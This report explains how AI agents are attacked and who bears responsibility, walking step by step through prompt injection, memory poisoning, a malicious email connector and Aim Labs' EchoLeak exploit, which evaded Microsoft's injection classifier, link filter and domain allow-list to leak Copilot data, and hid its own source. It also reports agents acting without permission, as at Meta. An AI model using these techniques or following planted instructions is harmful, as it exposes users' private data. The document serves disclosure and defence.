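# Security risks of AI agents, and how responsibility for them is divided between model developers and the businesses that build on them

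## How AI agents are built, how they fail, and who can be made to answer

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using software tools. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent can read an inbox, query a database or run a program, then take in the result and continue, sometimes for hundreds of steps without anyone approving each one. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and file expenses. Most of these businesses rent a model over the internet from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rather than train their own, and build or buy the rest of the agent.

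That arrangement makes it hard to assign responsibility for failures. If an agent leaks a customer file, the weakness may lie in the model, the software around it, a tool a third company wrote, or the access somebody granted at installation. The company that pays for the damage may not be able to fix the fault.

### One request, followed through the loop

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness, a set of tools and an environment. The model is the trained network that generates text in response to text. The harness is the software that passes text to the model, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. Tools are the services the agent can use, such as email, a calendar or an expenses system. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and networks it can reach.

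*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), shows how these parts work in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Codex's harness first assembles a prompt, the whole text that the model will receive. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. Each message carries a label for its role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority). The harness sends all this to a server, which converts the text into tokens, the numbers that stand for fragments of text. The model then generates tokens that continue the text.

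The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool. Here it outputs a request for a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, because it only produces text that names a tool and fills in the details. The harness runs the command on the user's computer, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model can then use the file's contents to request an edit, which the harness makes. This repeats until the model returns a closing message instead of another tool request. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed (Bolin's example), the harness sends the entire history again with the complaint at the end.

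So the model can act only through ordinary software, which could refuse any action. There is no similar barrier for its inputs. The user's request, the company's instructions and the contents of any file or web page the agent has opened all reach the model in one prompt.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness supplies memory by saving text and putting it back into the prompt. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Microsoft 365 Copilot and similar assistants also save facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and reuse them in later conversations.

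Permissions limit what an agent can do with its tools. In Anthropic's own products, users can choose whether each kind of action is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked. For example, a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before inviting anyone. Such limits do not always cover every tool an agent uses. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a walled-off area of the computer, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools that users connect from elsewhere. Those tools have to enforce their own limits.

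### The parties

Six parties recur in disputes about agents.

1. The model developer trains the model and releases it, by rental or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). Nobody else can retrain a rented model.
2. The cloud or agent platform supplies the computers on which the agent runs, or a ready-made kit for building one.
3. The tool supplier writes the connectors through which the agent reaches email, databases or payments. Many now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for linking models to tools and data.
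4. The deployer is the business that builds or runs an agent on a model made by someone else. It chooses the tools and grants the permissions.
5. The user gives the agent its tasks, as an employee of the deployer or as its customer.
6. The injured outsider loses data or money through the agent's actions. This person has no contract with the model developer, and often none with anybody in the chain.

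*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, has a similar list but leaves out outsiders who are harmed.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains models and also writes the Codex harness, though a customer can use Codex with another company's model. A single prompt can also have two authors. Bolin explains that when Codex calls OpenAI's servers, they set the content of the system message, while the software on the customer's side supplies the tools and the other instructions.

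### How agents fail

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who types the instructions in. For example, the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers found that it would swear on command. Simon Willison, a programmer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", would call most such tricks jailbreaking and keep the term for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). He draws the distinction because developers who confuse the two tend to think the worst outcome is a rude or embarrassing answer, which they regard as the model vendor's problem, and so they ignore a danger to their own systems.

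That danger is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where the agent will read it, without ever interacting with the agent directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C, gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply.

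The comparison in David C's title explains why this is hard to repair. SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed-in data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. Role labels in the prompt don't separate them either. Developers can train a model to give more weight to a system message than to a web page, but that only makes the model less likely to follow instructions planted in the page. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the computer security term "confused deputy", which means a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using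 its own.

He wrote in December 2025, and injection attacks have since become much less likely to succeed. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, discusses an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned and published in August 2026, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models. He would like more independent confirmation and doubts that any such defence would catch an innocent-looking instruction to install a malicious package.

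Injected text can also outlast the conversation in which it arrives. An attacker can poison an agent's stored memory by inserting a sentence, which the harness then adds to later prompts as if the user had asked for it. Microsoft (2026) searched 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that attempted this. The prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses seeking promotion, including one that sold security products, so the possible attackers include ordinary marketing departments. Microsoft did not measure how many of the attempts worked, but said that success varied between products and over time.

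Sometimes the tool an agent uses is itself malicious. The security firm Koi Security examined postmark-mcp, a connector that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its publisher had copied the code of Postmark's own connector and released it under the same name. The first fifteen versions worked properly, but the next added one line that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports 1,500 downloads a week. The attack involved no injection. Even a model that perfectly resisted planted text would have made the same harmless-looking request to send an email, because the theft happened in code that the model never read.

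Excessive permissions rarely start an incident, but they determine how large it becomes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example. A company uses a support agent to sort customer tickets and look up accounts. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier and gives it broad access at start-up, without a proper review. An attacker takes over the component. Because the system checks permissions only once, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive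 tasks, but much of the current market does not follow this advice.

Many deployers rely on a human to approve risky steps, but the evidence for that safeguard is poor. In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). The developers of one product held that users who gave the agent a task had consented to everything it then did. The testers got around this with web page instructions that were hidden from the user but that the agent could read in the raw text. In both products, weak isolation then let the testers reach internal resources the agent did not need. People often approve dangerous steps even when the danger is visible. When Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published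 that figure to support its own automatic check, which it estimates would have stopped 89% of the commands, but the low human refusal rate is a concern regardless of how the two compare.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum in March 2026. A colleague had an AI agent analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for over two hours engineers without authorisation could see large amounts of sensitive data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe another kind of error, in which an agent follows its instructions too literally. In their example, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime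 might switch off security updates because they require a restart.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) divides the risks more finely, into ten categories. OWASP is a non-profit known for its rankings of software weaknesses. The list gives a named incident for six of the categories. The four without one are the abuse of identities and privileges, forged messages between agents, failures that spread from one automated system to the next, and people's misplaced trust in machines that sound confident. The Meta episode came three months later and fits the last of these fairly well.

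### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The attacker plants instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by reading the private data and sending it to the attacker. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents this kind of theft, even if the model would follow any planted instruction.

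The outward channel is usually the easiest to give up, since an agent that can read neither private data nor outside content is not much use. It is also easy to overlook. An agent can leak a password just by loading an image from a web address that contains it, because the owner of that address can read the password in the server's log. In July 2026 Willison described a subtler leak. Anthropic had built Claude's page-reading tool not to open addresses the model had made up, but the tool would follow links on pages it had already read. The researcher Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice telling AI assistants to find their user's profile by spelling out the name, one link at a time. Paul learned the user's name, home city and employer from the site's log. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. In June 2026 OpenAI took a blunter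 approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. Planted text can still distort the answers a user gets in that mode.

The trifecta matters for dividing responsibility because the risk comes from combining tools. An email connector, a customer database and a web browser may each be safe alone but dangerous when connected to the same model. The deployer or the user normally connects them, and Willison concludes that model vendors cannot protect people who mix tools for themselves. But sometimes a supplier combines the capabilities, as one of his own examples shows. GitHub's official connector could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes, so it had all three capabilities in one tool. The trifecta also does not cover every loss. An attacker who wants a fraudulent refund needs only planted text and an agent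 that can make payments.

### Responsibility and liability

Security responsibility is the job of preventing, finding and repairing a weakness, regardless of who pays if it causes harm. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to answer for a breach of law. People in the industry often use "responsibility" for both. Anthropic describes its defences against injection, says that "these safeguards are not a guarantee", and asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent. This division of security work is sensible because only the customer knows what the agent's job requires, but it leaves open who pays when both sides have done their part and an attack still succeeds.

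Responsibility is also hard to prove. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that when several agents together approve a payment, scattered logs and opaque reasoning can make it difficult to tell which component or design choice caused a mistake. They advise organisations to define legal accountability for agents in their policies, but an internal policy binds only the organisation that adopts it, so the supplier and anyone outside the organisation who is harmed can still dispute who is responsible.

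Five routes determine who bears a loss. Contract usually comes first, because a deployer that rents a model has accepted the developer's terms. These may include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover stated kinds of losses or legal claims for the other party. They usually include a liability cap, which limits how much one party can recover from the other. Suppliers commonly base the cap on the fees the customer has recently paid.

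People who have no contract with the defendant can still sue for negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, which makes it harder for victims of a data leak to recover their losses. Product liability holds a manufacturer responsible for harm caused by a defective product. In many legal systems this liability is strict, meaning that the victim need not prove carelessness. Legal systems differ on whether software counts as a product and whether lost money or data counts as damage.

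Regulators can fine a company or order it to change its practices even if no victim sues. The fine normally goes to the state. An insurer covers a policyholder's losses in return for a premium, within the policy's limits and exclusions. Insurance does not settle who was at fault, and an insurer that has paid can often take over the policyholder's claim against whoever caused the loss.

### A hypothetical case: the online shop

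In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a support agent on a rented model and has paid the model developer $60,000 in the past year. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. One day it receives an email that appears to be a complaint about a late parcel. The email also contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to collect the shop's customer records and send them to an outside address. The harness puts the email into the prompt, the model responds with a series of lookup requests, and the harness runs them. The agent sends out 40,000 customer records. The shop loses $2 million, which is $50 per record and about 33 times its yearly bill for the model.

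The shop combined all three parts of the trifecta. It could have followed a rule that David C takes from an exchange between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under that rule, the agent could have opened only the sender's own orders. The model developer could have trained the model to resist the planted instruction more reliably, and the supplier of the lookup tool could have limited how many records one conversation may retrieve. The 40,000 customers could not have prevented any of this. They dealt only with the shop, so their complaints will reach the shop first.

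## EchoLeak: an office assistant that could be made to leak data, repaired by its supplier

In the hypothetical case, an online shop lost its customer records to a hidden instruction in an email. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could fail in much the same way. Copilot is a widely used assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could send an employee one email and receive private company data in return. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Aim Labs named the weakness EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

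Weaker versions of the attack already existed. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. EchoLeak needed no click and got past several safeguards.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the material that employee can open, including emails, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. It adds the most relevant passages to the prompt alongside the question, and the model, then OpenAI's GPT-4, uses them to write an answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Although only employees can use a company's Copilot, anyone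 can email text to the mailboxes it searches.

The attacker's email first had to pass a classifier, a program Microsoft had trained to detect and block prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the email's recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. A request to gather information looks like ordinary office correspondence. Ravia adds that such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce.

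Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. Search systems of this kind commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pick the passages closest to the question. A short email would match few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one with many sections, each written as a guide to a common topic such as taking leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. An employee who asked about leave could then bring the email into the prompt without knowing it existed. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but gives no success rate.

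The prompt now contained the employee's question, internal documents and the attacker's instructions, which told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address the attacker controlled. Ravia mentions no safeguard at this point, so the outcome depended on the model, and GPT-4 followed the instructions. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it. The attack could take only what was already in the conversation: the retrieved passages, earlier messages, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

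Copilot could not send emails on its own, so Aim Labs used its answers to get the data out. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for links, headings and images, and Microsoft had written a filter that removed links to outside addresses. But in Markdown, a link's address can appear either right beside the link text or on a separate line further down, like a footnote, and the filter missed the second kind. An attacker could use such a link to steal data from an employee who clicked it. To avoid needing a click, Aim Labs had the model put the data in the address of an image instead, because a browser requests the image from that address as soon as it displays the answer.

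The last barrier was Microsoft's content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many of Microsoft's own services were, and some of those fetch outside pages on request. Aim Labs first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found a preview service in Teams that did not require this. The browser requested the image from Teams, Teams forwarded the request to the attacker's address, and the data appeared in the attacker's server log.

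Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have revealed the email, so the email also included an instruction never to refer to it. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public documents, the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Some of these failures are easier to repair than others. The link filter and the Teams relay were ordinary software, so a programmer can permanently close a gap in either, but a classifier or a model can only be made less likely to fail.

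### Who repaired it, and why it was not OpenAI

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft made the first repairs in April and finished in May, about four months after the report. It made the changes on its own servers. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the advisory of 11 June, in which Microsoft told customers that the flaw was "fully mitigated" and that they did not need to do anything. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim Security waited for the repair and published its findings the same day as the advisory.

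There was also little that customers could have done earlier. Ravia writes that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* mentions two settings that Microsoft offers, one to keep external emails away from Copilot and a newer one for emails with a sensitivity label. Both make the assistant less useful. If the first was available before May, Ravia's claim is too strong, but customers who didn't know about the flaw had no particular reason to switch it on. They were exposed to the risk for four months without being able to judge it. There was a good reason for the secrecy, since early publication would have given attackers the method.

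Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia says the company confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked against a product in use, but their timeline records no use by attackers. The assurance that no customers were affected rests largely on Microsoft's word, because customers would have struggled to check it themselves. The browser's request went to a Microsoft address and would have looked like normal traffic. However, Microsoft does not seem to have played down the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

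The attack needed a model that would follow planted instructions, yet the advisory named Copilot and not GPT-4. One reason is that most of the failures were in components Microsoft had built. Microsoft had decided that an outsider's email could appear in the same prompt as internal files, and it had written the link filter, drawn up the list of permitted domains and run the relay in Teams. A more resistant model from OpenAI would have made the attack less reliable, but any injection that succeeded could still have leaked data by the same route.

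The other reason is that only Microsoft could change the faulty software. The flaw's entry in a public database, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which means that the software runs only on the supplier's servers. One change by Microsoft therefore protected every customer.

A similar flaw in an OpenAI product supports this explanation. ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email could contain hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company might never have seen it in its monitoring. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI, which made the model and ran the agent, had a fix in early August. In both cases, the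 company that ran the agent fixed the flaw. Neither case showed who would have paid for a loss, because no victim came forward.

### The same assistant, built by its deployer

Suppose a manufacturer had built its own version of Copilot from a rented model, a search tool, its staff mailboxes and a chat page. The same long email would cause the same leak. The model developer could train its next model to resist such emails better, but the manufacturer would have to make almost all the other repairs itself.

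Reddy and Gujral recommend that the assistant's search tool use internal sources by default and include outsiders' emails only when the employee asks for them. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" under such a rule, but in their table of defences they mark the rule as unable to stop the zero-click leak. The table is theoretical, as they ran no experiments. Their claim in the text is more convincing when an employee asks about internal projects, since the model cannot follow instructions in an email that never enters its prompt. The rule gives less protection when an employee asks for a summary of the week's inbox, because that request includes outsiders' emails.

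The manufacturer would also have to control what its chat page does with an answer. It could remove all links and images, however they are written, or display only plain text. If it wanted to keep images, it would need its own list of permitted domains and would have to check whether any service on the list forwards requests to outside addresses. It could remove such a service from the list, but only the service's owner could repair it. Reddy and Gujral also advise keeping logs of prompts, sources and outgoing requests. Without these logs, the manufacturer could not find out whether anyone had used the flaw before the repair, or tell its customers whose data had been taken.

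For a business that builds its own assistant, the hardest part might be learning about such a flaw at all. Reddy and Gujral say that more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024, which gives outside researchers a good reason to study it. Nobody outside the business is likely to test a private tool, and no public advisory would cover it. Ravia warns that self-built assistants that read untrusted text may have the same weakness. Aim Security sold protective software for such assistants, so it had an interest in saying so, but the warning is plausible because little in the first half of the attack was specific to Microsoft. Willison counts a dozen products that had similar leaks before Copilot in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a post named after Ravia's. All of them combined the three capabilities of his lethal trifecta.

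### ReLeak in 2026

Copilot itself was still vulnerable to zero-click attacks after Microsoft's repair. On 3 December 2026 the same research team, by then called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more under the name ReLeak. Each began with an unread email containing hidden instructions, which Copilot retrieved when the user made an ordinary request. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three ways the data could leave: through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. The sandbox for such code failed to block outgoing traffic, although Microsoft's documentation described it as doing so.

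The image route closely resembled EchoLeak. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that the browser loaded the image and so sent the data to the attacker through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Closing the relay in Teams had evidently not removed the general problem that a long list of trusted services is likely to include some that attackers can use as relays.

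Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026. Microsoft says that no customers were affected, Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, but the researchers said that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Other leaks turned up in the meantime, including one from June that needed a single click, which Underhill (2026) describes in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In its notice for a further entry in the register, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, Microsoft again tells customers that they need do nothing.

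Under this arrangement, customers do not have to fix leaks themselves, but new leaks can still appear, and customers have to trust that researchers will find each one before an attacker does. Microsoft's competitors do not promise anything better. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

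### Do criminals use the method?

ReLeak was the work of researchers who reported what they found, though some reports make it sound as though criminals were behind it. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), for example, refers to hackers and a campaign. Evidence of criminal use has to come from elsewhere, and during 2026 it became fairly solid, at least for attempts.

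Google searched an archive of the public web, which takes in two to three billion pages a month, for typical injection phrases. It had its Gemini model sort the matches by intent, then checked the results by hand. Most were harmless or self-serving, such as pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, and hidden instructions for assistants to recommend a business. Only a few injections were meant to steal data, and those were crude. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the starting number. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search of web pages cannot find injections sent by private email, as in EchoLeak.

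Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a more determined attempt on a web page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI ad checker approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against an ad checker in use. It ranks injections by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can seldom see which ones worked. Most of the evidence on this question has the same limitation, so a lack of confirmed victims is only weak reassurance where successful attacks would probably go unnoticed.

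Criminals can now buy ready-made tools for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an agent that summarises the week's meetings will read the hidden instructions. Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls these methods experimental and had not seen them used regularly or on a large scale. It suspects that criminals have had little reason to change because deceiving people works so well.

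By the autumn some attackers were trying to manipulate people and AI assistants with the same email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails written to do this. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that another firm, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and demanded payment of invoices for around $88,000. They posed as messages from the target company's founders or chief executives and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. These are standard invoice fraud tactics, but the emails also contained something new, an instruction for email agents written in invisible characters. Similar instructions have appeared on web pages. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*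 (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

Criminals do use indirect injection, though the evidence is much stronger for attempts than for successful thefts. Alibaba Cloud, which rents computing power to businesses, has used it too. In December 2026 it said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and for the agents' operating instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the prompts were part of the company's measures against abuse. A deployer that screens only messages from strangers would not have caught them.

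## How far model developers can harden a model against prompt injection

Once the EchoLeak email had entered Copilot's prompt, the attack depended on GPT-4 following the email's instructions, which it did. Developers have trained newer models to ignore such instructions far more often. In some of their tests, fewer than one attack in a hundred now succeeds. But success rates vary enormously between tests, and there are good reasons to doubt that any developer will bring them to zero.

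### Why the model has to guess

Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model together, in what Rijo (2026), *Explaining prompt injection*, calls one undifferentiated sequence of tokens. An obvious proposal is to build models with a separate channel for data, so that they could never treat the text of a web page as instructions.

That would help, but it would not solve the problem, because users often want an agent to follow instructions that somebody else wrote. A programmer who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation steps in the README. An office worker who asks an agent to deal with the morning's emails wants it to act on a colleague's request for last month's sales figures. Whether a sentence is an attack depends on who wrote it, what the user wanted and what the action would lead to. The model usually has to infer all of this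 from the text, much as an employee does with an email that appears to come from the boss.

### Training, ranking and filtering

The main defence is to train the model on attacks. A developer sets up simulated tasks with injections planted in the emails, web pages or files the model will read, then rewards the model for finishing the user's task and penalises it for carrying out the attacker's. The difficulty is finding enough good attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the existing ways of testing models as a bottleneck and presents a model, GPT-Red, that the company trained to write attacks automatically. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve against each other. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for finding attacks that worked.

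This training can go too far, since a model that treats every request in an inbox as an attack is useless for handling email. OpenAI has noticed a mild form of this problem in its newer models, which sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection, according to *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site.

Developers also train models to rank the sources of instructions, and OpenAI calls its ranking the instruction hierarchy. If a shop's system message forbids refunds above $100 and a customer demands $500, the model should follow the shop's rule. It should give no authority to a refund demand that appears in a web page. The ranking works very well when the attacker is the user. By August 2026, about 0.05% of these direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive through content the model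 reads. A plausible reason for the gap is that a role label assigns one rank to a whole message, but a single email or file can contain both material the user wants the agent to act on and material an attacker planted.

Classifiers add a further check. Some, like the one the EchoLeak email got past, scan text before the model reads it. Others examine the model's answer or proposed action before the harness acts on it. Making a classifier stricter also makes it flag more harmless text, and when attacks are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the attacks it catches. Suppose an office receives 100,000 emails a month, ten of which contain injections, and its classifier catches 99% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails. It will stop about ten attacks and about 1,000 harmless emails.

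A developer can send a flagged request to a different model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that reports the company's tests of the model, says that when certain classifiers block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer it instead. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), points out that every successful attack in the card's tests ran on the fallback model. Opus 4.8 had already looked weaker than the earlier Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026), summarising that model's card, gives an attack success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 when attackers adapted their attacks on coding agents. A classifier can therefore reduce one danger while passing a document containing malicious instructions to a model that is easier to fool, and the deployer may believe it is relying on the newer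 one.

### The tests of 2025

Two large studies in 2025 showed that many defences gave little protection against persistent attackers. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Andy Zou and colleagues reported on a public competition in which participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. They tried to make the agents break their deployment rules, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. Participants could type instructions to an agent directly or plant them in material it would read.

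DevContentOps' *AI Agents Crumble Under Real-World Attacks* (2025) describes a study in which participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against AI agents. A little over 60,000 succeeded, or about one in thirty. Every agent failed at least once, some within ten queries. The researchers found no meaningful correlation between a model's size or sophistication and its resistance, so deployers cannot rely on a bigger model to be safer.

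*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The reported attack success rate for most of them had been near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with methods tuned to it, including automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

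The original evaluations had mostly used fixed sets of attacks. A defence can learn to recognise a fixed set without becoming much harder to beat, but a real attacker who fails can reword the attack and try again. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker generous conditions, and some of their methods needed access to a model's internal calculations, which a criminal attacking a rented model would not have. Even so, a success rate means little unless the developer says who the attacker was and whether the attacker could adapt.

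### What the developers report in 2026

OpenAI now uses GPT-Red for testing as well as training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. The table gives the share of GPT-Red's indirect attacks that succeeded against six models. For the GPT-6 models, each figure is 100% minus the robustness score OpenAI published.

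| Model | Date of figure | Successful indirect attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | August 2026 | 3.32% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | 2.94% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 2.87% | 鲍 |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | 4.20% | 鲍 |

Attacks succeeded about one eighteenth as often against Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement did not fully carry over to the other GPT-6 models. Attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra, and 20 times as often against GPT-6 Luna, the model that free ChatGPT users received in October. If the October test was as hard as the August one, Luna also did worse than its predecessor. A deployer that rents a smaller model to save money therefore gets one that is much less robust than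 Astra.

The 0.21% figure also needs some caution, because OpenAI tested Astra with the same kind of automated attacker it had used in training. A test by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates the security of AI systems, avoids that problem. It used 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier in 2026, covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, people had written these attacks months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to it. Neither test shows how Astra would fare against skilled people who had time to study it.

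In another OpenAI test that resembles an injection attack, an agent had a browsing task but no internet connection, only a simulated message board with planted posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But OpenAI reported rates of 3.77%, 27.0% and 52% for Sol in three tests, which gives some idea of how much a rate depends on the design of the test.

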